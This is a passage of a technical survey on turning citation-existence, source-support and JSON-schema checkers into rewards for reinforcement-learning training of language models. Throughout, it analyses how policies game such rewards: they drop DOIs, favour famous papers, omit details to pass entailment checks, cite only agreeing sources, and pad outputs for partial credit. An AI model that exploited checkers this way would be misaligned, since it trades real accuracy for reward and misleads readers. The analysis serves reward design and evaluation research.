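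The other fields don't always correct the mistake. By Goyal's formula, a reference with the right title and year but completely wrong authors scores at least 66.7 + 40 = 106.7 and passes. Goyal reports that the verifier accepted no invented references in a test of 47 references, but it judged 35 of them valid, so at most 12 can have been invented. The verifier also rejected about 7.7% of the genuine references, especially preprints, conference papers and works with short titles. Training against it could therefore push a policy away from citing preprints.

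### Which part of the reference is wrong

A reference with the wrong year still helps a reader find the paper, but an invented reference doesn't correspond to any real source. Three recent systems classify these errors differently.

*Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) presents CiteTracer, a program for auditing the references in papers. It uses twelve codes in three classes. "Real" covers exact matches and harmless differences in format. "Hallucinated" has separate codes for errors in the title, authors, venue, year, identifier and minor details. "Potential" covers cases that a checker can't settle, such as a nickname in place of a full name or a source that scholarly indexes don't list. The program checks its stored records first, then any links in the reference, then scholarly databases, and finally the web. It stops as soon as it finds evidence that the reference is real.

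*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses only two labels, "real" and "fake". It labels a reference fake if any of its main fields disagrees with the record, apart from small differences such as those between a preprint and its published version. The third system, from *CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026), first finds the closest real publication. A language model then scores the match from 0 to 10, and two thresholds turn the score into a label of "exact", "minor" or "major". A major error means no sufficiently similar publication exists.

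By their published rules, the same two mistakes would receive different verdicts:

| Checker | Real paper, year wrong by five | Real paper, all authors wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CiteTracer | Hallucinated: year | Hallucinated: authors |
| CiteAudit | Fake | Fake |
| CiteCheck | Minor | Minor |
| Goyal's verifier | Valid | Valid, if the year is right |

Rates of "hallucinated references" from different checkers therefore can't be compared directly. For training, CiteCheck's three-way labels are probably the most useful, since a reward can give partial credit for a real paper with a faulty detail. But the deduction for a faulty detail should be small, because CiteCheck is least reliable at classifying minor errors. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 81.7 out of 100 for minor errors and 98.3 for invented references. The test used physics references that another model had altered,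 so natural errors may be harder or easier to classify.

Finer labels also help a developer find the cause of an error. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) separates fabricated values from substituted ones, which belong to a different real paper or to another version of the same paper. Substituted values suggest that the system retrieved the wrong record, and a harsher penalty on the policy may do little if the search tool is at fault. *HALLMARK* (2026) sorts 14 types of error by how much work a person needs to do to detect them. A program can test for some of these, such as a publication date in the future, before it sends any lookup requests.

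A checker that does well on clean records can do poorly on real ones. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 accepted all 3,586 genuine references in their generated test, but rejected 48% (1,379 of 2,889) of the genuine references from real manuscripts and other scholarly sources. If GPT-5.2 were used as part of a reward, it would penalize a policy for nearly half of its good references. Their own system rejected 5% of the genuine references and missed 5% of the fake ones. CiteTracer caught 97.1% of 957 invented references from papers that two conferences had rejected, but that set contained no genuine references, so a checker that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

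Reusing stored verdicts can also cause errors. CiteAudit accepts a reference immediately if its numerical representation has a similarity above 0.92 to that of a reference already verified. A reference with one altered author could plausibly be that close to the real one. Goyal's cache avoids this risk by reusing a verdict only when all the stored fields match.

### Court decisions that no longer hold

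Invented references have caused particular trouble in law. In the 2023 case Mata v. Avianca, a New York court sanctioned an attorney who had filed a brief citing cases invented by ChatGPT. Search has reduced the problem but not eliminated it. Naboulsi cites a 2025 study that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in commercial legal research tools that retrieve from a case-law database.

A program can check that a court decision exists by searching a database such as CourtListener, but a real decision may no longer be valid law. An answer that cited Roe v. Wade (1973) as current US constitutional law would pass this check but be wrong, because the Supreme Court overruled Roe in 2022.

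Checking validity requires a citation graph, in which each decision is a node with dated links to the earlier decisions it cites, labelled "follows" or "overrules", for example. To check a citation, the program looks for an overruling link from before the date on which the answer is meant to be correct. An answer about the law in 1990 could cite Roe as valid, while one about the law today could not. For statutes, the program would need the text in force on the relevant date.

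Even this graph wouldn't always be enough, because a court may overrule one part of a decision and leave the rest in force. The checker then has to identify which part the answer relies on. CiteTracer, CiteAudit and CiteCheck compare bibliographic details and don't test whether a source is still valid. The same problem arises with scientific papers, since a retracted paper can keep its DOI and stay in an index.

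### Training a model to cite papers that exist

Goyal used the verifier as a reward to see whether a model could learn to cite real papers from memory. The policy, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, had no search tool. Goyal trained it with GRPO on 1,479 questions about COVID-19, with four rollouts per question, and tested it on 40 other medical questions.

For an answer with *N* references, the reward was

$$R = \frac{N_{\text{valid}} - 2N_{\text{invalid}}}{N} - 0.1\,\frac{k}{|S|}$$

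where *k* is the number of sentences without a citation and |*S*| is the total number of sentences. An answer with no references received −1.

The verifier rejected 85.5% of the policy's references before training and 76.7% after 750 steps, while the number of valid references rose from 168 to 287 across 160 answers. The rejection rate later rose to 79.7% by the end of training. Goyal chose the best checkpoint on the same 40 questions used to report the result, and ran each training setup only once, so 76.7% is probably slightly too low. The improvement was also smaller than the difference made by model size, since a 70-billion-parameter Llama model without this training had 68.5% of its references rejected.

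The share of the policy's references with a DOI fell from 54% to 14%. Goyal treats this as a sign of more careful citing, but the reward's design may also explain it. A reference fails if its DOI leads to a different paper, while a reference with no DOI gets a more forgiving search by title and author. Since the reward gives nothing extra for a correct DOI, leaving it out is safer, even though the DOI is the most useful part of the reference for a reader.

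The policy also moved toward famous papers. Mentions of the *New England Journal of Medicine* rose from 68 to 89. This helped on a question about irritable bowel syndrome, where the best answer went from two valid references out of eight to five out of nine. But on a question about how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the original model had cited a study on exactly that subject, while the trained policy cited better-known cannabidiol papers about anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. Goyal calls the verifier's signal "unspoofable" because it follows fixed rules, but the policy earned reward for these citations without fooling the verifier, because the papers exist.

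### Why the policy kept citing

The reward gave the policy a strong incentive to stop citing. If *v* is the share of valid references, the main part of the reward is *v* − 2(1 − *v*), or 3*v* − 2. This is positive only when more than two thirds of the references are valid. When fewer than one third are valid, it falls below −1, the reward for citing nothing.

The policy stayed well below one third. Its average reward was −1.56 before training and −1.31 at its best, so throughout training an answer without references would have scored higher than the policy's average answer. Yet the average number of references rose from 7.2 to 7.7.

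The most likely explanation is that the policy rarely or never produced an answer without references. GRPO can reinforce only what the policy samples, a point Lyu and colleagues made about judges' flaws. Naboulsi found that open-weights models almost never declined to give a citation, even when the prompt allowed them to.

The reward also doesn't gradually push the policy toward citing no references. Its main term is an average over references, so an answer with two randomly chosen references has the same expected score as one with eight. Dropping references helps only if the policy can tell which ones are bad or drops all of them at once.

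The policy might have found the shortcut of leaving out references in a longer run, or with more rollouts per question. Suppose two of four rollouts contain only invented references and score −2, another has one valid reference in six and scores −1.5, and the last has no references and scores −1. If we ignore the small penalty for uncited sentences, the answer without references gets an advantage of about 1.3, and the policy becomes more likely to write similar answers.

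Goyal looked for this kind of avoidance by comparing the number of references in answers with positive rewards. These answers averaged 2.5 references before training and 7.5 at the best checkpoint. The increase is weak evidence against avoidance, because only 1.9% and 2.5% of 160 answers had positive rewards, which is about three answers before training and four at the best checkpoint.

A developer can choose how high *v* must be for citing to earn more reward than omitting references. If an answer with no references receives *f*, the threshold is (*f* + 2)/3. Setting *f* to 0 would encourage the policy to cite only when more than two thirds of its references are likely to be valid. Setting it to −2 would give an answer with one valid reference among many invented ones a higher reward than an answer with no references. For medical answers, a model that gets three quarters of its references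 wrong probably should cite nothing, so the shortcut in Goyal's reward might have made the answers better for readers.

### Making invention impossible

A developer can also prevent invented references by limiting what the policy can cite. In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to find the paper that belongs at a missing citation in a scientific text. The model searches the Semantic Scholar index, reads the results, and selects one of the retrieved papers instead of writing a reference itself, so it can't invent one.

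The reward was 1 if the model chose the paper that the original author had cited and 0 otherwise. After training with GRPO, its accuracy on 299 test passages rose from 49.4% to 59.8%. Most of the gain came from better searching. The right paper appeared in the search results 68.1% of the time, up from 58.6%, and when it appeared, the model chose it 87.7% of the time, up from 84.2%.

The model still chose a different paper, or none, in about 40% of cases. Some of these papers may have been reasonable alternatives, since authors often have several suitable papers to cite. But every paper it chose, right or wrong, would have passed Goyal's existence check.

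The same principle works for a full reference list. The policy writes only an identifier after each claim, and a program replaces it with the authors, title, year and DOI from the stored record. The policy therefore can't garble those details, though any errors in the record remain. For web pages, Rao and colleagues suggest letting a model cite only addresses it has visited.

Under these restrictions, the policy can't cite a relevant work that its search tool fails to find. Where retrieval is good, though, the restrictions are a better solution than a penalty. Goyal's penalty left more than three quarters of the references invalid, while a program that accepts only retrieved records prevents invented references entirely. Every citation then passes the existence check, so the check can't favor one cited answer over another, and the reward has to depend on whether the policy chose the right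 source.

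## Checking that the source supports the claim

A policy that cites only real pages can still attach them to claims the pages don't support. To measure how often this happens, Onweller and colleagues had 14 models search the web and write research reports with citations. Their parser paired each sentence with its cited pages, and each pair got three yes-or-no scores. A program tested whether the page loaded, a judge decided whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence, and a judge compared the facts, numbers and dates in the two. A pair failed the last test if the page contradicted the sentence, lacked the information or left the matter uncertain.

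| Model | Link works | Same topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

GPT-5.4's links practically always worked and nearly always led to a page on the right topic, but fewer than half of its citations supported the sentence they were attached to. A reward that tested only whether citations resolve would have given these reports a near-perfect score. The gap between working links and supported claims is more reliable than the exact percentages, because the paper reports 130 research questions but its success rates are consistent with only 30 per model, and the researchers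 calibrated the fact judge by reviewing only 50 to 100 verdicts by hand.

In a second experiment, Onweller and colleagues varied the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150. The share of citations with supported facts fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the other two scores stayed above 92%. They attribute the drop to information overload, where a model that has read many pages mixes up which fact came from which page.

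The scoring method is another possible explanation. The judge saw one page at a time, so a sentence that combined facts from two pages could be marked as unsupported by both, and an agent that reads more pages probably writes more such sentences. Claude's figures may also be based on few citations, since at a limit of 50 calls they exactly match the fractions 48/49 and 30/49.

### Entailment, contradiction and insufficient evidence

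A source entails a claim if a reader who accepts the source must also accept the claim, and contradicts it if that reader must reject the claim. If the reader could accept or reject the claim, the evidence is insufficient. For example, a source might contain the sentence "The first Tay Bridge opened in June 1878 and collapsed in a storm on 28 December 1879."

| Claim | Relation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
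| The bridge stood for less than two years. | Entailment | It follows from the two dates. |
| The bridge collapsed in the summer of 1879. | Contradiction | The collapse can't have happened in both summer and December. |
| The collapse killed everyone on the train. | Insufficient evidence | The sentence doesn't mention a train. |

The first claim shares hardly any words with the source and still follows from it, so a checker can't just look for matching words.

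A useful test for borderline cases, suggested to human raters in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), is to put "according to the citation" in front of the statement and ask whether the result is accurate. The raters could also choose "partial support", or report that a page both supports and refutes the statement, which can happen when a news article has a correction at the bottom.

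Many checkers merge contradiction and insufficient evidence into one label, "unsupported". *MiniCheck* (2024), which describes a family of small support checkers, does this because contradictions were rare in its test data. A reward could reasonably punish a contradiction more than a missing detail, but contradictions are hard to recognize, so the extra penalty would depend on the checker's least reliable label. *Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested models that search a collection of documents for evidence and then label a claim. On FEVEROUS, a dataset of claims to verify against text and structured data, GPT-4o gave the right label with exactly the right evidence for 32.7% of the supported claims and 4.1% of the refuted ones.

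### From source text to verdict

Small checkers can read only a limited amount of text, so a program first removes menus and advertisements from the page and splits the rest into passages. The passages may overlap so that a fact at a boundary stays whole in at least one of them. For a long source, the program may also keep only the passages closest in meaning to the claim, which saves time but can discard the passage needed to check it.

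The checker then reads the claim beside each passage and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1. MiniCheck's rule for several documents takes the best score and compares it with a threshold *t*:

$$\text{supported if}\quad \max_j M(D_j, c) > t$$

Here *M* is the checker, *c* is the claim and *Dⱼ* is one of the documents. The same rule works for passages from a single page. If three passages score 0.03, 0.94 and 0.10, the best score is 0.94, and the claim passes at MiniCheck's usual threshold of 0.5.

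This rule works only if a single passage contains all the support. If one passage gives the Tay Bridge's opening date and another the date of its collapse, neither alone supports "The bridge stood for less than two years", so the claim fails. The program can join the passages before scoring them, but the checker is then more likely to miss something in the longer text.

*MiniCheck* reports that most checkers return scores close to 0 or 1, so small changes to the threshold make little difference. In training, however, it matters whether the reward uses the verdict or the raw score. If every rollout in a group passes, the verdicts are equal and no rollout gets an advantage. With raw scores, GRPO would magnify the tiny difference between 0.97 and 0.99.

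MiniCheck learned to combine facts by training on examples that GPT-4 helped to write. GPT-3.5 first split a claim into small facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support it only together, such as one giving the date a bridge opened and another the date it collapsed. GPT-4 then wrote a document containing all the sentences, and others that each left out one sentence. The claim stayed the same, so the checker could learn the right label only by detecting the missing fact. About 14,000 synthetic examples and 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset were enough to train the best version.

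### Small checkers and prompted judges

A developer can use a small trained checker or prompt a large language model to judge. Efficiency matters more in training than in evaluation because the number of checks grows so quickly. *MiniCheck* gives the example of biographies of 110 to 150 words, each containing 26 to 41 small claims. Checking every claim against five documents takes 130 to 205 checks per biography. A GRPO step with 64 prompts and eight rollouts each would produce 512 biographies and need about 67,000 to 105,000 checks.

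The best MiniCheck model, with 770 million parameters, cost $0.24 to run on about 13,000 test claims, compared with $107 for GPT-4. At those 2024 prices, a single training step that required 100,000 checks would cost about $2 with MiniCheck and $820 with GPT-4. AlignScore, an earlier checker about half MiniCheck's size, cost $0.20 on the same test.

*MiniCheck* measures accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines ten datasets with human labels. It uses balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims that pass and the share of unsupported claims that fail, so guessing scores 50%. MiniCheck scored 74.7%, GPT-4 75.3% and AlignScore 70.4%. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* reports that a later and larger version, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, took first place on the benchmark's public ranking.

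Newer judges now score higher on some kinds of text. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists scores from January 2026 in *Binary Fact-checking on MeetingBank*, *Binary Fact-checking on MediaSum* and *Binary Fact-checking on REVEAL*. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. They are second-hand and may depend on each judge's prompt.

| Checker | MeetingBank (meetings) | MediaSum (interviews) | REVEAL (statements with retrieved evidence) |
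|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.6 | 80.2 | 93.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0 | 85.4 | 88.0 |
| MiniCheck | 77.8 | 74.3 | 91.0 |
| AlignScore | 76.5 | 75.8 | 92.2 |

GPT-5 leads the small checkers by about ten points on meeting summaries, but on REVEAL the difference is small and AlignScore beats Claude. A developer could sensibly run a small checker on every rollout and a stronger judge on a sample, to find out where the small checker fails on the developer's own data.

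A checker with a good average score can still do poorly on the text that matters most here. On ExpertQA, which contains answers to specialists' questions, none of the 18 checkers in *MiniCheck* scored above 60.0%. *DeepFact* (2026) found much the same with claims from deep research reports. Its own verifier, built for such reports, was right 83.4% of the time, but the best traditional fact-checker was right only 58.5% of the time. A reward built on a checker this weak would be very noisy and possibly biased.

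Splitting sentences into smaller claims helps locate an error, but it doesn't reliably make the checker more accurate. In the LLM-AggreFact tests, splitting raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy by 0.3 points, lowered the best MiniCheck model's by 1.4, and multiplied the cost by two to four.

### Entailment as a reward

In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) used an entailment model as the reward for training a summarizer. They worked with XSum, a collection of BBC news articles in which the opening sentence serves as the summary of the rest. That sentence often contains details the rest of the article lacks, and human raters found only 23.6% of these reference summaries fully supported. A model trained to imitate them therefore learns to add unsupported details.

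The entailment model received the article as the premise (the text to accept) and the generated summary as the hypothesis (the text to test). Its output was "1" for entailed or "0" for not entailed, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "1". A second term kept the policy close to the original summarizer. For an article *x* and a summary *y*, the total was

$$R = (1-\alpha)\log P(\text{entailed}\mid x,y) + \alpha\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

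where π is the policy, π₀ is the original summarizer and α sets the balance between the two terms. Because of the logarithm, a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.7 and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. The policy therefore gains most by removing plainly unsupported content and almost nothing by making a good summary slightly safer.

Three raters then judged each of 100 summaries per model and were told to answer no if they found even a slight fault. The results below are for the 11-billion-parameter models.

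| Training | Entailed, by the model used as reward | Supported, by human raters | Covers what matters, by human raters | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 21.7 |
| Imitation, with unsupported examples removed | 74.5% | 31.3% | 61.3% | 20.7 |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.2 | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 20.1 |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.1 | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 17.7 |

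The weaker restraint doubled the share of summaries that people found supported, and the same entailment model achieved much less as a filter on the training data. (The last two rows also differ in sampling temperature, so α isn't the only cause of the difference between them.)

Some of the improvement came from omitting details. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the entailment verdict changed between two stages of training. In 27 of them the summary had dropped a detail, such as the reason for an arrest, and in 13 it had replaced a specific phrase with a broader one, such as "returned to Earth" for astronauts who had "landed in Florida". The raters thought the shorter summaries covered the important points better. But XSum summaries are single sentences, and readers of a long report would probably miss the details more. A much smaller policy, with 220 million parameters, collapsed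 into writing summaries about half as long as the references.

The gap between the first two columns is more worrying. Before training, the entailment model must have passed at least about half of the summaries that the raters rejected, even if it passed every one they accepted. After training with α = 0.1, it must have passed at least 88% of the rejected summaries. These figures are approximate because they compare rates from the full test set with ratings of 100 summaries. The policy had removed most of the errors the entailment model could detect, so most of the remaining errors were ones it couldn't detect, and further training against the same model could do little about them.

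Later work changed how much text each verdict covers and what earns a reward. Roit and colleagues gave the whole summary one verdict, at its last token. This works for one sentence but gives the policy very little information about a report with 50 claims. Zhu and colleagues trained their research agent with a citation reward that scores each sentence separately. *Dr.Credit* (2026), another training method for research agents, has a judge split each cited claim into its factual parts and allows partial credit. Other researchers began to reward the evidence behind a verdict as well as the verdict.

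### Asking for the evidence as well as the verdict

A checker can reach the right verdict by luck, or from prior knowledge instead of the source. Requiring it to quote the passage that decided the verdict makes both problems easier to detect. A program can search the source for the quoted words using very little compute, and a person can read two sentences instead of a whole page. The policy can also quote its evidence, so that the checker only has to compare the claim with the quotation and the text around it.

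He and colleagues trained a verifier to name its evidence, using the identifiers of stored passages instead of quotations. For each claim, the model could search up to three times before giving a label and a list of passages. The researchers compared the list with a "gold" list of correct evidence. Their GRPO reward was

$$R = w\,R_{\text{label}} + R_{\text{evidence}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

A correct label earns 2 points, and the required format earns 1. The evidence score is the number of passages that appear on both lists, divided by the number that appear on either. The weight *w* prevents lucky guesses from earning the label points. For supported and refuted claims, *w* is 1 if the model found all the gold evidence, 0.5 if it found more than half, and 0 otherwise.

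Suppose a claim has three gold passages, and the model correctly answers "support" but cites two of them and one irrelevant passage. It gets 2 × 0.5 = 1 point for the label, 2/4 = 0.5 for the evidence and 1 for the format, for a total of 2.5 out of 4. If it had guessed "support" without citing any gold passage, it would have received only the format point.

On FEVER, a set of short claims that wasn't part of the training data, the results were:

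| Model | Right label | Right label and all the evidence | Right label and only that evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, before training | 62.8% | 47.2% | 19.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, after training | 69.6% | 55.9% | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o | 74.3% | 60.4% | 41.1% |

Before training, the small model cited incomplete evidence for about a quarter of its correct labels. GPT-4o did better here, but on FEVEROUS more than a third of its correct labels had the same problem. A score based only on labels would have counted these as successes. Training raised the last column by 30 points, mostly because the model stopped citing passages it didn't need, while label accuracy rose by only seven points.

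The weight seems to have mattered. Without it, the share of the Qwen model's answers that included all the gold evidence fell sharply after about 60 training steps, even though the reward still included a separate evidence score. He et al. think the model had learned a shortcut, such as answering "support" after verifying only one part of a claim.

Their reward gives 2 points for a correct "not enough info" label even without evidence, so a model that has found nothing does best to give that answer. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the model's joint accuracy (label and evidence) on "not enough info" claims rose from 63.7% to 90.3%, and nearly all of the improvement in overall label accuracy seems to come from this label. That caution is useful in a fact-checker, but a checker used as a reward would fail good citations if it gave this label too readily when the evidence was hard to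 find. The researchers had also removed about 30% of the data, keeping only claims that GPT-4o could label perfectly when given the evidence, so these figures may understate the trouble that ambiguous claims cause.

*SEVA* extends this idea with a verifier that returns the matching evidence, its reasoning, a confidence level and a diagnosis of the error. This gives a developer more to audit, but a genuine quotation can still mislead. *MiniCheck* gives an example from an interview about whether airlines can control delays caused by weather and labor problems. One speaker begins, "I believe those are in their control", then immediately makes an exception for weather. The first sentence alone would seem to support the claim that airlines can control weather delays, so the checker should also read the text around a quotation.

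### Where support checkers go wrong

Some claims need more than one source. *Dr.Credit* gives its judge the example of a claim that a company launched in 2024 and raised $10 million, with one source for the launch and another for the money. The two sources together fully support the claim, but the launch source alone supports only part of it. Under a best-passage rule both sources fail, so the policy loses reward even though it combined them correctly. *Dr.Credit* uses the same prompt to score each source separately and then all of them together. The raters in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* similarly judged the cited pages as if they were merged into one.

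With joint scoring, however, a policy could add three useless citations to a good one and still pass. Scoring each source separately as well shows which ones contribute nothing.

A claim can match its source in everything except one figure. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of investment research by AI agents, describes a report that said a UK competition investigation into Amazon ended in February 2024, but the cited government page gave the closing date as 3 November. The topic, the company and the outcome were correct, so a checker that relied on general similarity would have passed the claim. In the benchmark, 10% to 20% of claims couldn't be verified from their citations.

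Units are even harder to check. Onweller and colleagues write that factual accuracy fell by approximately 42% as the limit on tool calls rose. Their tables show an average fall from 79.3% to 37.3%, which is 42 percentage points, or a relative fall of 53%. An answer that repeated "42%" would match the paper's wording and pass almost any checker, but a reader could easily take it to mean the relative fall.

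A program could look for each of a claim's numbers in the quoted evidence, which would have caught the wrong date in the Amazon report. But it would also reject numbers that the policy had calculated correctly. If a source gives sales of 40 million and then 50 million, it entails a 25% rise even if the number 25 doesn't appear in it. The grading instructions in *CryptoAnalystBench* (2026), a benchmark for cryptocurrency analysis, have a separate label for claims that a reader can derive from the source. Giving such claims to a stronger judge seems safer than failing them.

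Dropping a hedge changes a claim but leaves its topic and numbers the same. Onweller and colleagues *hypothesize* that models that cite more make more mistakes because their attention is spread over too many passages. An answer that presented this as a finding would reuse nearly all of their words, but the source doesn't entail it. Adding a hedge is usually safe, since a source that establishes a cause also supports the claim that there may be one. A checker that handles hedges correctly will therefore favor cautious wording, and some of that caution will be unnecessary.

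Long documents increase both kinds of error. If the program truncates the source, it wrongly fails claims whose support comes near the end. If it scores every passage and takes the best result, each passage is another chance for a false positive. A checker that wrongly passes 2% of passages would wrongly pass about a third of unsupported claims when it reads 20 passages per source, assuming independent errors. Errors on neighboring passages are probably correlated, so the real rate should be lower, but it will still grow with the length of the source. *MiniCheck* notes that its benchmark doesn't require a checker to combine evidence from distant parts of a text, so its accuracy figures don't measure that ability.

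Tables lose their structure when a program turns a web page into plain text. One row of the results from Onweller and colleagues would become "Claude Opus 4.5 90.0% 98.7% 95.7% 76.8%". Without the column headings, that line appears to support the claim that 95.7% of the model's citations were factually accurate, but 95.7% is its score for staying on topic. The program should keep the headings with every row, especially when it splits a long table into passages.

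The most basic error is to assume that a source supports a claim because both are about the same topic. In another of *Dr.Credit*'s examples, the claim is that a company launched in 2024, but the source only discusses the company's products. Onweller and colleagues' results show how much this error could distort a reward. If their judge had checked only whether the page was relevant, GPT-5.4 would have scored 93.7% instead of 47.7%. Including such near misses in a judge's prompt and instructing the judge to use only the supplied text both help, as *Dr.Credit* does.

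### Support is not truth

A claim can be true without support from its source. *Deep FinResearch Bench* describes a report that correctly gave the price of Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys as $35 billion but cited a page that, according to the Wayback Machine, had never existed. Roit and colleagues found a subtler case in a summary that called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador. They accepted the title as true, but the article never mentioned his job. Their entailment model passed most additions of this kind, and they suspect that its stored knowledge influenced the verdict. A checker with more knowledge of the world may be more likely to make this mistake.

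A claim can also be false even when its source fully supports it, because the source may be wrong. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), which studies how misleading documents affect research agents, uses a separate procedure to test a document's central claim. An agent searches the web for evidence for or against the claim, checks whether the institution named in the document publishes such work, and labels the document as real or misleading. One credible source that agrees is enough for the label "real". That is a fairly low standard, since one web page may have copied another. The procedure also needs several searches, while a support check needs none.

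Models are bad at checking from memory whether a claim is true, which makes it hard to reward truth directly. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study led by Matthew DeVerna, in which models relying on built-in knowledge scored about 0.1 to 0.3 on macro-F1, where 1 is perfect. The models had to distinguish fine degrees of accuracy, which is harder than judging claims true or false. They did better when the researchers gave them well-chosen evidence. The practical choice for a reward is usually to test whether the source supports the claim and to control separately which sources count, although source quality is hard to score.

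### Support is not use

A source can support a claim even if it played no part in producing it. A model may write a sentence from memory, search for a page that agrees and then add the citation. If the page supports the sentence, the reader can still verify it, and a support checker should accept it. The danger is that the model may leave out contrary evidence. If it opened five pages, and four contradicted the sentence while one agreed, it could cite only that one and receive the full score.

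A developer can partly check whether a cited page was the basis for a sentence by looking at the record of the rollout. If the policy first opened the page after writing the sentence, the page can't have been the basis for it. But a page opened earlier may not have influenced the answer either. For a stronger test, the developer can change the relevant fact in the retrieved page and run the policy again. If the page now dates the collapse to 1881 and the answer still gives 1879, the date probably came from the model's memory. This test needs extra rollouts, so it suits an occasional audit better than a reward that runs at every step. It also doesn't show which behavior is better, since ignoring a false date may help the reader.

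Tracing which sources were used is harder when several agents write a report together, because the agent that writes the text may never see the web pages. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), human annotators compare each sentence with the material available to the writing agent: a plan, short notes from the agents that did the research, and a numbered list of verified web addresses. The annotators also check the titles in that list, because the writing agent may have taken a fact from a title alone.

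Suppose a research agent misreads a page and puts the wrong year in its notes, and a writing agent copies the year and cites the page. The resulting sentence matches the notes but not the page. If the reward penalizes the writing agent, training will make it less likely to rely on notes, even accurate ones, and won't correct the research agent's misreading. The developer needs to check the sentence against both the page and the notes to penalize the agent that made the mistake.

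## Checking structure and required fields

Checking citations and support is easier when the policy returns a record with named fields instead of prose, because a program then knows where to find each claim and its source. A common choice is JSON, a plain-text format that writes data as pairs of names and values. An answer about the Tay Bridge could look like this:

```json
{
  "bridge": "first Tay Bridge",
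  "opened": 1878,
  "collapsed": 1879,
  "cause": "storm",
  "source": "S3"
}
```

Suppose the schema requires all five fields, limits both years to whole numbers from 1500 to 2026, and allows four causes: "storm", "collision", "fire" and "other". The record can then go wrong at five levels.

| Level | Example of a fault | What finds it |
|---|---|---|
| The text parses | The closing brace is missing | A JSON parser |
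| Required fields are present | There is no "collapsed" field | A schema validator |
| Types and ranges are right | "collapsed" holds "December" or 18790 | A schema validator |
| Fields agree with one another | The bridge opened in 1879 and collapsed in 1878 | A rule written for this kind of record |
| The content is correct | The cause is "fire" | A comparison with the source or a known answer |

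Standard JSON Schema can't compare two years, so the developer has to write the rule that a bridge opens before it collapses. A record that wrongly gives "fire" as the cause of the collapse would still pass that rule and every test above it. The program can only catch that error by comparing the record with something outside it.

If the developer has a reference record, the program can compare the values one by one, though exact comparison gives no credit for near matches. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers "United States" where the reference has "American" and scores 0 for that field. Without a reference, a person or a model has to check the values against the source.

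Singh and colleagues had 21 models fill JSON records from texts. GPT-5.4's records passed the schema 99.97% of the time, but only 82.5% of the values matched the reference, and 48.6% of the records matched it completely. Both averages give more weight to complex schemas. Exact matching makes errors look more common than they are, and the models ran with reasoning off or at its minimum. The company that produced the benchmark also ranks its own model on it.

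Other work also suggests that output can fit its schema and still contain wrong values. For *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), three of the researchers checked 100 records that a model had extracted from web pages. All the records fitted their schemas, but the researchers changed 272 of the 858 values. In *ExtractBench* (2026), 90% of the output for one kind of document was valid, but only 12.5% passed the full test.

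### Credit for partly valid output

An all-or-nothing reward gives 1 to a valid record and 0 to anything else. With GRPO, a group in which every rollout fails therefore teaches the policy nothing. If each rollout is valid with probability *p*, the chance that a group of *G* rollouts contains both valid and invalid ones is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

With eight rollouts per group, only about 8% of groups provide any signal when *p* is 1%, and nearly all do when *p* is 50%. The figure falls back to about 8% when *p* is 99%, so the reward also provides little signal once the policy has mostly learned the format.

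A graded validator gives partial credit. The reward in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) is 1 for a complete record, 0.5 for valid JSON with missing or wrongly typed fields, and 0 for text that doesn't parse. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) calculates partial credit by dividing the number of field names that appear in both the output and the schema by the number that appear in either. If the Tay Bridge record lacked "cause" and had an invented field called "engineer", four of the six names would match, giving a ratio of 0.67.

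Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, use a finer scale. Their validator scores the fraction of tokens that are correct. If the text doesn't parse, the validator splits it at the error, adds padding, and scores the rest. Adding correct tokens therefore raises the score even if the errors remain. A record with 4 wrong tokens out of 40 scores 0.90, and adding 40 correct tokens would raise it to 0.95. Where a schema has optional fields, a policy could raise its score by adding easy ones.

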